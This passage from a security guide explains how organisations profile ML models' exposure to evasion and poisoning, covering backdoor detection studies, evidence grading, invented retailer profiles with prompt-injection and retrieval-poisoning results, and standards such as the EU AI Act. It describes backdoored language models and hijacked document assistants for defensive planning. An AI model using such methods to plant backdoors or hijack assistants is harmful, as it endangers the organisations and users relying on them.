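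It also depends on the model having memorised the poison. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested this on a backdoor triggered by a kind of message rather than a fixed phrase. Only 1 of 512 sampled outputs related to the backdoor. They propose training a clean reference model to match the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 harmless prompts, then looking for other prompts on which the two models differ. They tested eight backdoored models on 518 groups of prompts and scored how well the ten groups where the models differed most pointed to the backdoor. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the scores ran from 0.30 to 0.80, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 for a random order. However, they had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. An owner whose prompts never touch the relevant subject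 might see nothing unusual.

Finding the exact trigger is even harder. Hughes, Xing and colleagues backdoored a few hundred models in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, then searched for the triggers with full access to the weights and knowledge of the attacker's goal. Their best method recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time. Two others, including the gradient-based GCG attack, never recovered it because they kept finding general jailbreaks that worked just as well. Hughes and colleagues argue that a defender has to know the attacker's goal, because a normal model has many behaviours that resemble backdoors, such as answering in Spanish when given "Respond Spanish:". The other two scanners don't need this knowledge, but a person still has to decide whether the behaviour they find is malicious.

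All these figures come from backdoors that researchers planted. Yan, Mo and colleagues, in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, note that detectors score well on standard benchmarks, but that it is unclear whether they would find real-world backdoors. There is little real-world evidence to test them against, since *Compositional Threat Analysis* found no public case in which investigators had confirmed a learned backdoor in a released model. Such backdoors may be rare, or nobody may have been able to find them.

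A clean scan lowers the chance only of the kinds of backdoor that the scan can detect. Suppose 1 in 100 downloaded models has a backdoor with a fixed output, and a scan catches 88% of these, as Microsoft's did. A model that passes then has about a 0.12% chance of having such a backdoor. If the scan also flags 5% of clean models, only about 15% of the models it flags have a backdoor, so the team should investigate a flagged model before accusing its supplier.

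These scans also don't check for poisoning without a trigger, such as an attack that raises the error for one group of customers. They miss anything outside the weights, such as a false document in a retrieval store or an instruction an attacker planted in an assistant's saved memory.

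## Writing the profile of each model

Once a team knows who can reach a model and how badly the model fails under attack, it should record both in a *profile* that someone else can check. Each profile covers one model and gives the evidence for every entry.

### The fields

| Field | What to write |
|---|---|
| Model and version | Name, version, training date and a hash of the file |
| Base model | The exact checkpoint and its hash, or "none" |
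| Training method | Algorithm and main settings, plus any adversarial training and its budget |
| Data sources | Each source and its rough share, who labels the data, how often someone retrains the model |
| Access | Who can reach the inputs, outputs, weights and training data, and any query limit |
| Consequence of failure | The cost of each kind of wrong output, and who would notice it |
| Evasion results | Attack, budget with its distance or unit, sample size, date, result with margin of error, evidence grade |
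| Poisoning results | Attack, budget as a count and a share, number of seeds, date, what the attack damaged, evidence grade |
| Untested attacks | Every attack that outsiders could attempt and the team hasn't tried, with the reason |
| Owner and review date | One named person and one date |

The version is harder to record when a model keeps learning after deployment. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Releases New AI Security Guidance*, the NCSC advises reassessing the security of each new version of such a model, possibly several times a day. That is practical for some results but not for others. An evasion result applies to one set of weights, so a spam filter that retrains every night needs a new figure every night. Because a poisoning result applies to the training pipeline, it stays relevant until someone changes the algorithm, filters or data sources.

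NCSC's *Machine learning principles* suggests listing a model's uncertainties and the bounds on its values among its limitations. The bounds determine which altered inputs a tester should count as valid when assessing evasion, and they limit how far a single poisoned record can shift a linear model.

### Keeping the results apart

A manager with thirty models will probably ask for one score per model. Suppose a team tests two models against four attacks and records the share of attempts that fail.

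| Attack | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 95% | 72% |
| Availability poisoning | 97% | 71% |
| Subgroup poisoning | 94% | 73% |
| Backdoor | 2% | 72% |
| Average | 72% | 72% |

The averages are equal, but anyone who can get data into A's training set can plant a backdoor that works 98% of the time. Attackers choose which attack to use, so A's resistance to other attacks doesn't protect it from this one. The average also depends on which attacks the team happened to run. If the team tried a fifth attack and A resisted 97% of attempts, A's average would rise to 77%, even though the backdoor would still work 98% of the time.

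Multiplying susceptibility by exposure gives a score that hides how much the risk would change if more people could reach the model. Suppose one model fails 90% of the time and 10% of users can reach it, while another fails 10% of the time and 90% of users can reach it. Both score 9%. If both models are later opened to everyone, the first score rises to 90% and the second to 10%. A team has to combine susceptibility and exposure to decide what to fix first, but it should record them separately, calculate the score from those entries, and keep them.

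### Grading the evidence

An attack success rate of 3% could come from a month of determined attacks on the model or from a supplier's brochure. Each result could carry a letter to show what kind of evidence supports it. The scale below is one suggested way to assign the letters and is not a standard.

| Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A | An adaptive test of this model, or an exact calculation |
| B | A published test of the same model, or a standard test that nobody adapted to it |
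| C | Inference from the model's family or from a closely related model |
| D | No evidence |

For grade B, "the same model" means the same weights with the same input processing. A published test of a checkpoint gives only grade C evidence about a fine-tuned copy, because fine-tuning changes the weights. For poisoning, grade B requires a test that used the same training pipeline.

The grade matters most when the result is good, so a low attack success rate graded B deserves more suspicion than a high one graded B. If a standard attack fools a model 90% of the time, a better attack could only raise that figure, but if it fools the model only 3% of the time, the attack may have been weak, as the original attack on defensive distillation was.

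MITRE uses a similar label for the attack techniques in ATLAS. Its *Updates* (2025) introduced "technique maturity", which has three levels, Feasible, Demonstrated and Realized. Feasible is the lowest and means that a technique has worked in a research or academic setting. *ATLAS* (2026) rates acquiring public AI files, such as models and datasets, as Realized, and searching journals and conference papers for details of a victim's methods as Feasible.

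A technique's maturity can help a team decide what to test first, but it can't replace the evidence grade, because maturity describes the technique in general rather than its effect on a particular model. For example, a Realized technique may be useless against a model that no outsider can reach. Even a technique rated only Feasible may work every time against a model that nobody has tested.

### What a model's family can tell the team

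Teams may be tempted to use Grade C entries because they take little effort. A team could write entries like "boosted trees, easy to evade" or "random forest, hard to poison" for all its models in an afternoon, and might look for an official table to copy from.

*Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, classifies 40 algorithms and maps six threats and seven sub-threats to vulnerabilities and 37 security controls, but it barely links the algorithms to the threats. Its list of algorithms has columns for the type of data, the kind of learning and how easily a person can understand the decisions, but none for threats. The only sub-threat it ties to a kind of learning is the corruption of labels, since only supervised learning needs them.

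Models shouldn't be ranked by the explainability column or by the number of known attacks on each kind. ENISA warns that decisions which are easier to understand can be easier to attack, but a ranking based on explainability would rate decision trees and linear models as weak and convolutional networks as strong. Convolutional networks are very easy to evade without adversarial training. Attack counts are misleading because, as ENISA notes, classification is so popular that researchers have documented many more vulnerabilities in it.

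Another column marks the algorithms that return a probability with each prediction, which would help a score-based attacker. ENISA leaves this column blank for random forests and XGBoost, although the usual software for both can return probabilities. The access field should therefore describe what the deployed service returns, regardless of the algorithm.

ENISA's suggested defences also need checking before anyone enters them in a profile as strengths. Defensive distillation and gradient masking can both make a weak model look strong. ENISA lists the first as a more resilient design and the second as a way to reduce the information a model gives out. Its suggestions against poisoning, which include bagging and TRIM, have better experimental support. ENISA cautions that adaptive attackers may get past some controls and that researchers don't generally evaluate controls in a standard way.

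The deeper problem with family entries is that models in one family differ so much. Demontis and colleagues found that regularisation alone made one linear SVM far harder to evade than another, yet the entry "linear SVM" would describe both.

Expectations based on a model's family are still useful for planning a test and for spotting a bad one. For boosted trees, the team would use a solver or a search, and would distrust a gradient attack that leaves the model with 98% robust accuracy. For a network fine-tuned from a public checkpoint, the team would first try an attack prepared on that checkpoint.

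Statistics about other organisations, even accurate ones, can likewise justify testing a particular model but can't supply the result. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), for example, cites research in which around 25% of organisations had been victims of AI data poisoning. That figure is hard to reconcile with the lack of any publicly confirmed backdoor in a released model, though much poisoning doesn't involve backdoors.

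### Four invented profiles

The next two tables show the completed records for four models at an imaginary retailer. All the names, dates and figures are invented. The first table covers everything except the test results.

| Field | Fraud detector | Spam filter | Photo classifier | Document assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 4.2, June 2026 | Build of 1 October 2026 | 1.3, March 2026 | Supplier's release 7, August 2026 |
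| Base model | None | None | Public image checkpoint, hash on file | Unknown |
| Training method | 600 boosted trees, depth 6 | Logistic regression on word counts, L2 penalty | New last layer, other layers frozen | Unknown |
| Data sources | 400,000 of the retailer's payments; customers' disputes supply the labels | 60,000 emails; user reports supply the labels; nightly retraining | 20,000 customer photos; staff supply the labels | Unknown for training; 100,000 documents in the store, some from suppliers |
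| Who controls inputs | Anyone with a card | Anyone with an email account | Any customer returning goods | Suppliers, through documents and emails |
| What outsiders see | Payment accepted or refused | Whether mail reaches their own test account | Refund granted or refused | Nothing directly |
| Weights | Private | Private | Public except for the last layer | Held by the supplier |
| Cost of a wrong output | €150 for a missed fraud | €1 for a spam email, €10,000 for a phishing campaign | €60 for a false refund | €20,000 for leaked data, €80,000 for a payment to the wrong account |
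| Untested attacks | Larger poisoning budgets | Poisoning aimed at one supplier's mail | All poisoning; marks on the goods themselves | Backdoor in the weights |
| Owner | Head of payments | Mail administrator | Returns manager | Finance systems manager |
| Review date | December 2026 | November 2026 | October 2026 | November 2026 |

The marks on the goods are easy to overlook because the customer makes them before taking the photo. MITRE's description of model access covers this case because it includes access to the physical environment where a system collects its data.

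The second table contains the test results. The retailer made a separate entry for each attack.

| Model and attack | Budget | Sample and date | Result | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud detector, evasion with a tree solver | Change the amount, time and delivery method | 500 frauds that it had caught, July 2026 | 31% ± 4 get through | A |
| Fraud detector, poisoning with suspicious payments that nobody disputes | 200 payments (0.05%) | 5 seeds, July 2026 | 8.3% of fraud missed, 8.0% without poison; within normal variation | A |
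| Spam filter, evasion by exact calculation | Add up to 5 words | 1,000 spam emails that it had caught, 1 October 2026 | 64% ± 3 get through | A |
| Spam filter, backdoor through false "not spam" reports | 300 emails (0.5%) | 5 seeds, September 2026 | 88% of spam with the trigger arrives, 4% without poison | A |
| Photo classifier, white-box evasion through the photo-resizing step | L∞, 4/255 | 1,000 photos of undamaged goods, April 2026 | 91% ± 2 pass as damaged | A |
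| Photo classifier, clean-label poisoning | – | – | Probably weak, because the frozen layers are public | C |
| Document assistant, injected instructions | 15 attempts on each task | 200 tasks in a published test of the same release, August 2026 | 12% ± 5 of tasks hijacked | B |
| Document assistant, false documents in the store | 3 documents (0.003%) | 100 questions, September 2026 | 58% ± 10 answered falsely | A |
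| Document assistant, backdoor in the weights | – | – | Unknown | D |

The spam filter's evasion figure is quick to update after every retraining. The filter is a linear model that counts words, so the attacker's best move is to add the five words with the most negative weights, and a program can compute the exact result for 1,000 emails. The backdoor test takes several training runs, so the mail administrator repeats it only when the pipeline changes.

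An A doesn't guarantee that the test matched what an outsider can do. The 91% success rate against the photo classifier comes from an attack with access to every weight. A customer would have only the public layers and would have to train a surrogate for the last one, so their success rate might be much lower.

### Ranking the four

Ranked by their highest success rates, the photo classifier comes first at 91%, then the spam filter, the document assistant and the fraud detector. This order ignores how often anyone attacks and what each success costs. An estimate of the yearly loss through each route is

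expected loss = attacks a year × success rate × loss per success

Unlike the percentages in the comparison of models A and B, these losses can be added, because each is an amount of money lost through a different route.

| Route | Attacks a year | Success rate | Loss per success | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document assistant, false documents | 4 | 58% | €80,000 | €185,600 |
| Document assistant, injected instructions | 10 | 12% | €20,000 | €24,000 |
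| Fraud detector, altered payments | 2,000 | 31% | €150 | €93,000 |
| Spam filter, false reports | 4 | 88% | €10,000 | €35,200 |
| Spam filter, added words | 50,000 | 64% | €1 | €32,000 |
| Photo classifier, altered photos | 500 | 91% | €60 | €27,300 |

The document assistant now ranks first at €209,600, followed by the fraud detector at €93,000 and the spam filter at €67,200. The photo classifier, which is the easiest model to fool, has moved from first place to last at €27,300.

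Now suppose the retailer stops suppliers from adding documents to the store, but staff still give the assistant suppliers' emails to summarise. Closing the first route lowers the assistant's expected loss to €24,000, which puts it last, slightly behind the photo classifier. The assistant is still as easy to mislead as before, so the 58% should stay in its profile in case the retailer reopens the store to suppliers to save staff time.

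The attacks per year are the least reliable numbers in this calculation because they are usually guesses. With one false-document attack a year instead of four, the assistant's original total would have been €70,400, and it would have ranked second, barely ahead of the spam filter. The team should try a few plausible values and not defend a ranking that changes with each one.

Untested routes are a bigger problem, because leaving them out of the sum counts their losses as zero, so a team could lower a model's total by not testing it. For a grade C entry, the team can calculate the loss as if the attack always worked. If someone tried to poison the photo classifier once a year and each success cost €30,000, the classifier's total would be at most €57,300. That is still below the spam filter's total, so the test can wait. The team can't calculate a maximum loss this way for the backdoor in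 the assistant's weights, because nobody has a sensible estimate of how often a supplier's model contains one. The team should list that entry next to the ranking as an open question.

### Identifiers for each attack

Different teams may call the same attack "prompt attack", "injection" or "hidden instructions", so adding an ATLAS identifier to each result lets the organisation search all its profiles at once. NCSC's principles link to some of the relevant techniques. A newer NCSC paper divides attacks on machine learning into seven classes, according to Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems*. The table matches these schemes to profile entries. Its NCSC column is an interpretation based on the class names.

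| Profile entry | ATLAS | NCSC class | ENISA threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered inputs | AML.T0015, prepared with AML.T0043 | Model input manipulation | Evasion |
| Injected instructions | AML.T0051 | Model input manipulation | None |
| Queries by outsiders | AML.T0040 | Model characterisation | Oracle |
| Poisoned training data | AML.T0020 | Training data poisoning | Poisoning |
| Backdoor in a supplied model | AML.T0018.000 | Malicious model training, or model artifact manipulation | Poisoning |

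"Oracle" is ENISA's term for learning about a model by studying its answers to chosen inputs. One cell is empty because ENISA's list appeared before prompt injection became a common concern. The other two NCSC classes, model inversion and attacks on hardware, fall outside a profile of evasion and poisoning.

For purchased models, the last two NCSC classes in the table distinguish a supplier training a backdoor into the model from someone else altering the finished file on its way to the customer. Checking a hash can reveal the altered file but not the supplier's backdoor. Digital Watch also reports that NCSC links each class to one or more of eight attacker goals, such as degrading performance, embedding hidden behaviour and evading detection. Because a class can be linked to several goals, the profile still has to define what counts as a successful attack.

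The record should include the ATLAS version as well as the identifier, because the names and number of techniques change. A 2024 copy of the data kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists AML.T0015 as "Evade ML Model", but MITRE now writes "AI" instead of "ML". The September 2025 release had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques, and MITRE has revised the data since. Organisations that follow the Australian guidance may want to add NIST's identifiers, because the guidance uses them to label its risks.

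### Model cards and machine-readable inventories

Many developers publish a *model card*, a short document describing a model's intended uses, training data, test results and limitations. The owner of a fine-tuned or purchased model can use the card to fill in the first few fields of the profile. Test results from a card get a B at best, and only if the card gives the attack and the budget.

A card is written for people, but an organisation with hundreds of models also needs a record that software can search. CycloneDX, a standard format for listing the components of a software product, has had a component type for machine learning models since version 1.5. A list of this type that includes models is an ML bill of materials, or "ML BOM", a term used in the UK Government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*. Most of the profile fits into version 1.6 of the format.

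| Profile field | Place in CycloneDX |
|---|---|
| Version and file hash | `version`, `hashes` |
| Base model | `pedigree`, under `ancestors` |
| Training method and data sources | `modelCard`, under `modelParameters` |
| Test results | `modelCard`, under `quantitativeAnalysis` |
| Limitations and untested attacks | `modelCard`, under `considerations` |
| Access, evidence grade, ATLAS identifier, owner, review date | Custom `properties` |

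Test results are the hardest part of the profile to record in CycloneDX. A performance metric has fields for a type, a value, a confidence interval and a "slice", which can name a subgroup, but no separate field for the attack or the budget. The team should put those details in the custom properties or link to the full profile. The base model is easier to record, and software can search the listed ancestors for any checkpoint.

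The full profile shouldn't be public, because an attacker could learn from it which five words to add and which trigger phrase worked. NCSC warns that publishing too much about a model's performance, architecture and training data can help an attacker. MITRE describes attackers who search for papers by a victim's own staff, because knowing the architecture lets them build a more realistic surrogate model. The retailer could give its customers a model card with the spam filter's purpose and limitations, share the attack success rates only with its security staff, and store the working attacks where only the testers can open them.

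## Acting on the profiles and keeping them current

Once a profile shows how a model can fail, the team can restrict access to the model, control its data sources, harden it, replace it with another kind of model, add a second check on its outputs, or accept the risk. These responses take very different amounts of work, and some of the easiest leave the model unchanged.

### Choosing a response

The team can compare measures by their net benefit:

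net benefit = expected yearly loss before − expected yearly loss after − yearly cost of the measure

The cost should include any extra errors on ordinary inputs.

**Restricting access** is usually the cheapest choice when outsiders don't need the access they have. The imaginary retailer's largest expected loss was €185,600 a year, from false documents that suppliers put in the assistant's store. If staff took over the uploads and removed any payment details, spending two hours a week at €40 an hour, the retailer would close the whole route for €4,160 a year. It can't do the same for the spam filter, because strangers have to be able to send email.

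Query limits are a weaker restriction. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), a European standard, requires developers who let customers query a model through an API to guard against attacks by that route, for instance by limiting the rate of queries. A limit slows an attacker who searches by trial and error, but it hardly affects one who prepares the attack on a surrogate model and may need only one query.

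**Controlling data sources** is the strongest defense against backdoors, because tests and scans of the finished model can easily miss them. Planting the backdoor in the retailer's spam filter took 300 false "not spam" reports. If the filter counted at most three reports a month from each account, a spammer would need 100 accounts to plant it within a month. With fewer accounts, he could spread the reports over a longer period, so the team should work out how many false reports could still be counted under the limit and repeat the poisoning test with that number.

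Good records make poisoning easier to undo. ETSI recommends recording at least the source and date of public training data, so that developers can tell whether a reported attack affected their dataset. Without those records, the owner may have to discard everything from a source and retrain.

**A second check** works best when there are few outputs to check and a mistake is expensive. The retailer could phone a supplier, on a number it already has, before paying into a new account. If the call catches 95% of false account numbers, the expected loss from false documents falls to €9,280. With 200 account changes a year and €10 per call, the check costs €2,000 a year. The check saves slightly less than closing the store to suppliers, but it also catches false account numbers that arrive by email.

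The savings from the two measures can't be added together, because both prevent many of the same losses. After choosing one, the team should recalculate the loss before considering another.

A second model is a cheaper check than a person but usually a weaker one. Suppose an attack gets past one model 60% of the time and the other 10% of the time. It gets past both 6% of the time if their failures are independent, and up to 10% if they overlap. An attacker who knows about both models can design inputs to fool both, which could raise these figures. Two models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint are a particularly poor pair because their failures are likely to overlap.

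**Hardening** makes sense when outsiders must be able to send inputs and there are too many for people to check. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, so it pays only if

A × (s₀ − s₁) × L > N × d × c

where A is the number of attacks a year, s₀ and s₁ are the success rates before and after, L is the loss per successful attack, N is the number of ordinary inputs, d is the fall in accuracy and c is the cost of an ordinary error.

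Suppose hardening the retailer's photo classifier would cut the success rate of altered photos from 91% to 40%. With 500 attacks a year and a loss of €60 per successful attack, this would save €15,300 a year. If hardening also lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points on 200,000 ordinary photos a year, and each extra error cost €3 in staff time, it would cost €24,000 a year plus training. Excluding training, hardening would break even at about 784 attacks a year.

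**Accepting the risk** is reasonable when every available measure costs more than it saves and the organisation could afford a bad year. An expected loss of €20,000 a year could mean 20 losses of €1,000 every year or one loss of €1 million every 50 years, and a small company might survive only the first. The profile should record who accepted the risk and the date for reconsidering that decision. Nobody can make an informed decision to accept a grade D risk, because there is no evidence of its size.

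### Why changing the model family rarely settles the matter

A new kind of model may be more robust but worse at its ordinary job. Suppose the retailer could replace its boosted-tree fraud detector with a neural network that lets through 20% of altered payments instead of 31%. With 2,000 such payments a year at €150 each, this saves €33,000. But if the network misses 11% of ordinary fraud instead of 8%, and there are 10,000 ordinary frauds a year, also at €150 each, the retailer loses an extra €45,000.

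Resistance to one attack is also weak evidence of resistance to another. Demontis and colleagues tested random forests that withstood transferred poisoning, but another forest did badly against carefully chosen label errors. Kantchelian and colleagues hardened boosted trees against one kind of change, and they became easier to evade with others. An attacker who finds one attack harder will try others, so the team has to test the replacement against every attack in the old profile.

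Until then, the new profile has only grade C and D entries. The old model may have had a bad result graded A, but from that result the team at least knew what to guard against.

Changing model family makes more sense when the new model makes a specific problem easier to handle. With a linear model, the team can calculate evasion results exactly after every retraining. The owner of a nearest-neighbour model can remove a poisoned example's influence by deleting the example, without retraining. Either benefit could be worth a small loss of accuracy, but a large loss would be hard to justify.

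### When an entry stops being valid

A change to the model or its surroundings can make some entries out of date and leave others intact.

| Event | Entries to replace | What the team can keep |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on new data | Evasion results | Poisoning results, if the pipeline and sources are unchanged |
| Fine-tuning | Evasion results, and poisoning results for the new training stage | Records of the base model's data |
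| Compression, such as quantisation | Evasion results and backdoor scans | Records of the training data |
| New base checkpoint | All test results | Access and consequence, if the service is unchanged |
| New data source | Poisoning results, then evasion results after retraining | Evasion results until retraining |
| Wider access | Access, the list of possible attacks and the ranking | Results for attacks already tested at realistic budgets |
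| Newly published attack | Good results that the attack might worsen | Bad results, as minimum estimates of the damage |

Further training can make a model more or less susceptible. In the 2025 tests by Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning on a few dozen poisoned examples gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a backdoor, and training on about 100 examples chosen to counteract the backdoor then weakened it. Even training meant as a defence can leave a model more susceptible than an earlier test showed, as it did for the agents in Zorz's 2026 report.

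In *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, adversarially pretrained image models ranked near the top after brief fine-tuning but lower after longer fine-tuning, which suggests that a checkpoint's original robustness becomes a poorer guide the longer developers fine-tune it.

A supplier's new release can also change a model's susceptibility substantially. In Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, attackers hijacked Claude Opus 5 in about a seventh as many scenarios as Opus 4.8. Settings can matter too, as Grok's reasoning mode did in Cisco's tests. ETSI requires developers and operators to reconsider threats whenever someone adds or changes a configuration option.

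Quantisation rounds a model's weights, and for a linear model the possible damage has a simple limit. If the permitted values are h apart, rounding moves each weight by at most h/2, so the score of an input x moves by at most

(h/2) × ‖x‖₁

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute feature values. Take a 20-word spam email with a score of 3, in a filter whose largest weight is 2. Its minimum L1 perturbation is 3/2 = 1.5, so adding one word can't get it through. If h is 0.1, rounding could lower the score to 2 and raise the largest weight to 2.05. The owner can then guarantee a minimum of only 2/2.05, or about 0.98, and one added word might be enough. Rounding could equally raise the email's score and make it harder to disguise.

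In a deep network, the rounding errors pass through many layers, so a limit calculated this way is usually too loose to help. The team should instead attack the original and compressed networks on the same inputs. If the compressed network looks more robust, the team should first suspect gradient masking, which it can easily check for by preparing attacks on the original network and trying them on the compressed one.

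Replaying old attacks can save work after any change to the model. Suppose 640 of 1,000 altered spam emails got past last month's filter, and 610 of the same emails get past the new one. The attack's success rate against the new filter is then at least 61%, which may be all the team needs to know. If only 100 get through, the true rate could be 10% or much higher, because the emails were tailored to the old filter's weights. In that case, the team has to run the attack again against the new filter.

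### What the law and the standards require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is the only law among the texts a team is most likely to meet. It requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life (European Commission, *Article 15*). Where appropriate, providers must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, model poisoning and evasion. The Article sets no numerical threshold, but it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy and robustness.

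The Act's use of "robustness" can confuse readers of machine learning papers. Article 15 covers errors and faults under robustness, and attacks in a separate paragraph under cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) likewise separates adversarial causes of changed outputs from non-adversarial ones, such as a shift in the kind of data a model receives. Robust accuracy under attack therefore belongs under cybersecurity, and a good score on blurred photographs belongs under robustness.

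The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, partly because the supporting standards were late. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, which include remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of their role in products covered by Annex I. The Omnibus amended many parts of the Act, so providers should work from the consolidated text.

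Systems already in use before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. Replacing boosted trees with a neural network might count as a significant change, which is another factor to consider before switching model families.

CEN and CENELEC's draft standard prEN 18282, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, is meant to help providers meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15. It went out for comment in May 2026, and publication is forecast for 12 January 2027. The draft has clauses on poisoning tests, adversarial tests, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge and events that call for new tests. It treats corrupted retrieval data as data poisoning, which would include the false documents in the retailer's store.

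Following prEN 18282 is voluntary. If the EU cites the finished standard in its Official Journal, a system that follows it will be presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The draft aims for an appropriate level of security and lets providers justify alternative measures when a technique isn't reasonably attainable. It also has a clause on acceptance criteria, which providers should check for numerical thresholds when the final text appears. CEN and CENELEC (2025) have allowed AI standards to skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry. Any comments on a standard published that way are held for its next version.

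EN 304 223 is a finished standard, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it. It is binding only if a law or contract requires it, but an organisation that claims to conform must follow every provision containing "shall". One of these provisions requires developers and operators to re-run evaluations on released models that they intend to use. Another requires systems to withstand adversarial attacks, but the standard sets no numerical threshold for how well they must do so.

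The remaining documents are guidance. *Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems* (ISO/IEC 27090, published on 14 October 2026) is meant to inform organisations about AI-specific threats and how to detect and mitigate them. In the United States, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is a preliminary draft that applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. In autumn 2026, NIST was still reviewing comments on the project, now called the *Cyber SI Profile*.

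NIST is also preparing control overlays, which adapt its catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI. It has issued an outline for organisations that use or fine-tune predictive models, ahead of a public draft (NIST, 2026). NIST says organisations may adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

### What to ask a supplier

When a supplier won't let customers inspect a model, much of the profile comes from the supplier's answers. Besides the training records and file hashes needed to assess poisoning, the customer should ask for the items below. The last column gives the position in EN 304 223 on each item, which helps when negotiating with a supplier that claims to follow the standard.

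| Request | What a useful answer contains | Position in EN 304 223 |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion and injection tests of this release | Attack, budget or number of attempts, sample size, date, and whether safeguards were on | Developers should share test findings |
| Weaknesses the supplier can't fix | The possible harm and how to limit it | Developers must tell operators |
| Use of customers' data | Whether any customer's inputs or corrections go into retraining | Developers must tell operators |
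| Control over updates | Advance notice, preview access and a version the customer can keep using | Developers should help operators assess changes |
| Changes to system prompts and settings | A dated log | Developers should keep one and may share it |
| Permission to attack a test account | Permitted attacks and number of queries | Operators must test before deployment, with developers' support |
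| Help after an attack | A contact, access to logs and a way to restore an earlier version | Developers and operators should help users contain the damage |

The question about customers' data is easy to forget. If the supplier retrains one shared model on all its customers' corrections, another customer can poison it, and the retailer's checks on its own staff and suppliers won't prevent that.

With a test account, the customer can adapt an attack to the model and its safeguards and record the result as an A, instead of relying on the supplier's report. This requires only access to the outputs, although the attack may be weaker than one prepared with the weights.

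If the supplier refuses to answer, the operator may still choose the model. Under EN 304 223, an operator who uses a poorly documented model must justify the decision in writing, assess the risk and add controls to limit it. For the retailer's document assistant, those controls could include removing its permission to send messages and requiring a person to approve every payment.
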